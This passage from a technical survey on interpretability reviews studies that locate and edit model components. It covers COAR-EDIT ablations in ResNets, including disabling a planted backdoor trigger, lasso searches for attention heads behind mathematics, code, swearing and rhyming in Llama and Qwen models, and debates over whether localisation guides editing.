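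$$\tau = \frac{-0.20 - 0.01}{\sqrt{0.00625/4 + 0.0005/4}} \approx \frac{-0.21}{0.041} \approx -5.1.$$

Ablating this filter should raise the margin on the target photographs by 0.20 on average and lower it on the reference photographs by only 0.01, so the filter is a good candidate.

Removing a filter with weights of −0.9, 0.1, −0.7 and 0.1 on the same targets would raise their average margin by more, 0.35. But if its reference weights were the same, its statistic would be only about −1.6, because removing it helps two of the photographs and slightly harms the other two. COAR-EDIT therefore favours components with consistent effects over those with large but variable ones. With only one target, the target variance is zero, so only the references contribute to the denominator.

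COAR-EDIT uses the statistic to rank the components, but not to decide how many to ablate. Shah and colleagues treat that number, $k$, as a setting to choose by testing the actual network, for example on validation data. In principle, one could instead add up the weights until the estimated margin turned positive.

### Five editing experiments

Shah and colleagues tried COAR-EDIT on five problems, one of them with two datasets.

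| Edit | Network | Components ablated | Examples used | Accuracy on the targeted inputs | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a single error | ResNet-50 | 3 in the case shown in detail | 1 target, 50 references | Every validation error corrected, one at a time | Median accuracy loss of up to 0.2% |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50 | 8 | 10 targets, 50 references | 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
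| Help the worst group in Waterbirds | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 210 | 10 targets, 10 references | 64% to 83% | No loss of average accuracy |
| Help the worst group in CelebA | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 26 | 20 targets, 20 references | 47% to 85% | Test accuracy 5 points lower |
| Disable a backdoor | ResNet-18 | 25 | 10 pairs | 37% to 84% | At most 1 point on clean images |
| Resist misleading text in images | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 | 15 pairs | 51% to 89% | Accuracy on clean images maintained |

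(The paper's main text and appendix disagree on some of the example counts. The main text gives 20 examples from each group for Waterbirds, and the appendix gives 25 pairs for CLIP.)

In the single-error experiment, the ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and ablating three filters corrected the error. The images whose margins changed most after this edit contained similar objects. Shah and colleagues repeated the procedure for every error on the ImageNet validation set, making one edit per error, or about 12,300 edits at the model's 75.4 per cent accuracy. Over a quarter of the filters ablated in these edits came from the last convolution layers of the network's final stage.

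An edit that lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on 50,000 validation images loses 100 correct answers to gain one. The experiment shows that the weights can be used to identify filters that matter for a particular image, but editing those filters is not a practical way to repair a classifier.

The class-forgetting edit also worked on sketches of fences and images of fences in unusual settings. Ablating 15 filters had a similar effect on each of three other classes, "folding chair", "military uniform" and "revolver". "Forgetting" overstates the effect, since 20 per cent accuracy is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among a thousand classes.

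Waterbirds and CelebA are datasets with misleading correlations. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and most waterbirds in its training images appear over water. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds over land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the classifier does badly on blond men. Editing the classifier to help this group lowered CelebA's overall test accuracy from 96 to about 91 per cent, but raised the average accuracy across groups from 84 to 90 per cent.

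Shah and colleagues point out that these edits don't need group labels for the whole training set, though the few chosen examples and the validation images must still be labeled. The researchers used the validation labels to track the worst group's accuracy when choosing the number of filters.

The backdoored model was a ResNet-18 trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the airplane images had a small blue square added. The network learned to associate the square with airplanes, so adding it to test images lowered accuracy from 89 to 37 per cent. The targets for the edit were images with the square, and the references were the same images without it. The edit raised the correlation between the network's outputs on such pairs from 0.41 to 0.92. A defender would need to know the trigger to make these pairs.

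The last experiment edited CLIP, which often misclassifies a household object if a word such as "taxi" appears in the picture. The researchers used artificial text to find the components to ablate and a validation set to choose how many. The edit also worked on photographs with real text, raising accuracy from 54 to 86 per cent.

COAR's weights evidently rank filters well enough to be useful for these edits, which ablated between 3 and 210 filters with extreme weights. The held-out test could not show this because it used random sets of more than a thousand filters in the ResNet-50.

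Shah and colleagues report the accuracy of the edited networks but not how close the predicted margins were to the measured ones. They also don't compare COAR-EDIT with edits based on a score that takes less compute, such as leave-one-out, which would be a natural comparison for an edit of three filters.

### Finding the attention heads behind a capability

The same kind of regression can help locate the parts a capability depends on. Bair and colleagues ablated random sets of attention heads in language models, recorded accuracy on a task such as mathematics, and fitted a lasso regression with one coefficient per head. They coded an ablated head as 1, so the heads with the most negative coefficients are those whose ablation lowers accuracy most.

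The approach borrows from compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from a few combined measurements. It rests on two assumptions: that only a small number $k$ of the $N$ heads matter much for the task (sparsity), and that their effects roughly add up (additivity), so the regression can treat interactions as noise. Under these assumptions, theory suggests that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to

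$$k \log(N/k).$$

For 5 important heads among 1,024, the formula gives about 27 times an unknown constant. Bair and colleagues treat the formula as informal motivation and use between 100 and 200 runs for most of their results.

For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used only 100 runs, each ablating 2 per cent of the heads, or about 20. They balanced the sets so that every head was ablated about equally often, in this case about twice. If each head had an independent 2 per cent chance of ablation in every run, about 13 per cent of the heads would never be ablated, and the regression would have no evidence about them.

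Two measurements per head are enough to find a head with a very large effect but not to rank the minor ones.

### What happened when five heads were removed

Bair and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models. They searched for heads using samples of GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MBPP (short programming tasks), and their own prompts for swearing and rhyming. They then ablated the top five heads for each task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, except for swearing, where it shows the average percentage drop in the number of swear words.

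| Model | Heads | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by no more than 3.7 points in any of these cases. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6.0 points on average. Replacing the outputs of the five mathematics heads with their means, rather than with zero, still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36.3 points. Ablating heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. These results are good evidence that the heads matter for mathematics, not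 just for one dataset or kind of ablation.

Bair and colleagues' results only weakly support their further conclusion that larger models depend more heavily on a few heads. Among the Qwen models, mathematics accuracy fell least in the largest. Among the Llama models, it fell by more percentage points in the 3B and 8B models than in the 1B model, but the 1B model lost 69 per cent of its original accuracy and the 8B model only 52 per cent.

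Unlike COAR-EDIT, the regression uses no reference examples, so it can also select heads that every task needs. The researchers found such universal heads in five of the six models, mostly in the first two layers, and removed them from the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one of these heads lowered mathematics accuracy by 81 points and general benchmark scores by 38, and the model often repeated the same sentence over and over.

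A head can also be specific to the format of a test rather than its subject. The researchers searched for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, they found heads whose ablation reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. But ablating the same heads did similar damage on MMLU, a general test that is also multiple-choice, and barely affected most other tasks. A researcher who had only tested hazardous knowledge might have concluded that the heads stored it.

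### Savings, and the comparison with ProxySPEX

A full greedy search ablates each head in turn, selects the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats with that head removed. A one-shot version measures each head once and takes the top five. The table compares both methods with the regression on Llama-3.1-8B, again by how much performance falls after ablating five heads.

| Method | Evaluations | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
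|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| One-shot greedy | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Regression, random sets | 100–400 | 39.5 | 9.4 | 85.4 | 28.3 |
| Regression, balanced sets | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

For mathematics, regression with balanced sets did nearly as much damage as full greedy search while using about a fiftieth as many evaluations. That fraction excludes the evaluations needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with ablation fractions of 1, 2 and 5 per cent. Trying all nine combinations without reusing runs takes 1,800 evaluations, which is more than one-shot greedy search needs.

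Full greedy search did better than the one-shot version, which suggests that the effects of ablating heads aren't quite additive. After ablating one head, the full search can find others that matter only when that head is gone. Some of the difference may be noise, since the searches used small samples.

ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees and extracts interactions from them, did about as well as the simpler lasso regression in a comparison on GSM8K. Removing the top five heads ProxySPEX found after 500 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, while removing the top five the lasso found after 300 lowered it by 41.1. The two methods were tested under different conditions, which makes it hard to tell which is better. ProxySPEX searched only the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16, while the lasso searched all 1,024. ProxySPEX's search was easier because those three layers contain the two heads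 that matter most for mathematics, but it had only a tenth of the 5,000 evaluations that Butler and colleagues had used for a range of that size.

The comparison covers one model and one task, and it tests only which heads each method ranks highest. It shows that a researcher can find a few very important heads without modeling interactions, but not that a linear model would predict the effects of ablating other sets of heads.

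### Necessary heads are not the whole capability

Bair and colleagues stress that the heads they found are necessary but not sufficient for a capability. In preliminary experiments, they kept a task's heads and ablated most of the others, and the model did badly, so the heads are not a compact module that contains the capability.

The mathematics heads illustrate the difference. Ablating two of them lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points. Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues linked the same two heads to arithmetic in 2024 and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. If the heads mainly pass these numbers on, ablating them would stop the model from adding even though other parts do the addition.

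The number of heads in a set is also a poor guide to how many of them matter. For swearing, full greedy search and the two versions of the regression each returned five heads. Ablating any of these sets cut swearing by 85 to 88 per cent, though the three had only one head in common. Ablating just the top head from the balanced regression cut swearing by 82 per cent, so the full set's success is little evidence that the other four heads have anything to do with swearing.

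### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the plausible assumption that a network should be edited where it stores the information one wants to change. The tests used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model could state correctly, such as the country a city is in.

To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and then restores activations one layer at a time. A layer's tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that restoring the layer's activations recovers. To edit each fact, they used ROME, which changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They made the edit at nine different layers and measured how much the probability of the false answer rose, as a share of the maximum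 possible rise.

A layer's tracing effect was a poor predictor of whether editing a fact there would succeed. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero at most other layers. If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, the correlation should have been positive. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

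This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that is also a problem for the assumption, because an edit that succeeds at almost every layer can't show where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues found little relation between tracing and editing success with other methods, models and datasets too.

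They then changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely. In this version, which they call fact forcing, the input contains the same kind of noise as in causal tracing, and the edit must make the model give the true answer. Tracing effects were related to editing success in this task, but explained only a small fraction of it. Choosing a layer that worked well on average was still better than using the tracing results to choose a layer for each fact.

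### The reply from component attribution

Shah and colleagues discuss this result and say that researchers disagree about whether localisation is useful. They cite other studies in which localisation methods found the right parts in controlled tests, and argue that their own five experiments support the view that localisation is useful.

Both sets of results can be right, because the studies tested different combinations of measurement and edit. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring activations, whereas ROME writes a new association into the weights. COAR measures the effects of ablations, and COAR-EDIT edits the model by ablating components. If removing a filter raised the margin in many measurements, removing it is a sensible way to raise the margin. The fact-forcing result is consistent with this explanation, since tracing became more informative when the edit was more similar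 to the tracing intervention.

An edit can match the measurement even more closely if it rescales the measured contributions themselves. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. The fine-tuned model recognised medical jargon less well than the general model, with 53.1 per cent of answers correct against 58.8. Keng and Sun wrote each answer's logit as a sum of direct contributions from attention heads and MLP blocks, then trained a multiplier for each contribution. The multipliers closed the gap with the general model. They apply only to the final sum, so they don't change what later components receive, and their effects add up exactly. For the same reason, the method misses a component's indirect effects through later layers.

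COAR-EDIT's success therefore supports using ablation measurements to choose which components to ablate. It is not evidence that the chosen filters store the information in question, or that another kind of edit would work best on them.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example of how a successful edit can mislead. It studied Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. An existing method finds the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each to make the model more truthful.

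This edit worked much better at the 16 chosen heads than at 16 random ones. That may be weaker evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness than it seems, because the method calculates the vectors from the same activations it uses to choose the heads. The vectors might be poor ones for the other heads.

To check this, Wang and Veitch used gradient descent to search for the best edit to a given set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, the best edit was about as effective as one that could change the attention output weights in every layer. At 16 random heads, it was often just as good. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found 5 where editing that head alone was as effective. None of the 5 had activations that distinguished true answers from false ones especially well.

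The objection applies less directly to ablation. A trained edit has many adjustable numbers and can add new information, so it may produce the desired behaviour from almost any location. An ablation can only override what is already there. Ablating five random heads had little effect on Llama's mathematics, so the choice of parts clearly matters. But several different sets may work equally well, as the three sets of swearing heads did.

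### What a successful edit shows about the component model

An edit tests only one of a component model's predictions, or a few if the researcher tries several values of $k$. A component model for the ResNet-50 makes $2^{22{,}720}$ predictions, one for each possible set of removed parts.

For the earlier made-up network with two backup components, leave-one-out produced the component model $3 + c$. Someone using it to lower the output from 4 to 3 would ablate $c$, and the edit would work exactly as predicted, even though the component model's prediction for ablating both backups is badly wrong.

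A successful edit may not confirm the component model's prediction, even for the set that was ablated. If the component model predicts that the margin will rise by 3 and it rises by only 0.5, the edit can still correct the error. A failed edit counts against the component model only if it had predicted success, because there may be no set of ablations that produces the desired change.

To use an edit as evidence about a component model, researchers should write down the predicted change before making the edit, then compare it with the change measured on new target and reference examples. Editing the same number of randomly chosen parts from the same layers shows how much of the effect depends on the choice of parts. Searching again with the original parts excluded shows whether a different set would have worked as well.

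Someone who only wants a better network only needs the edited network to do well on new examples of both kinds. The component model doesn't also have to be accurate for other sets of components.
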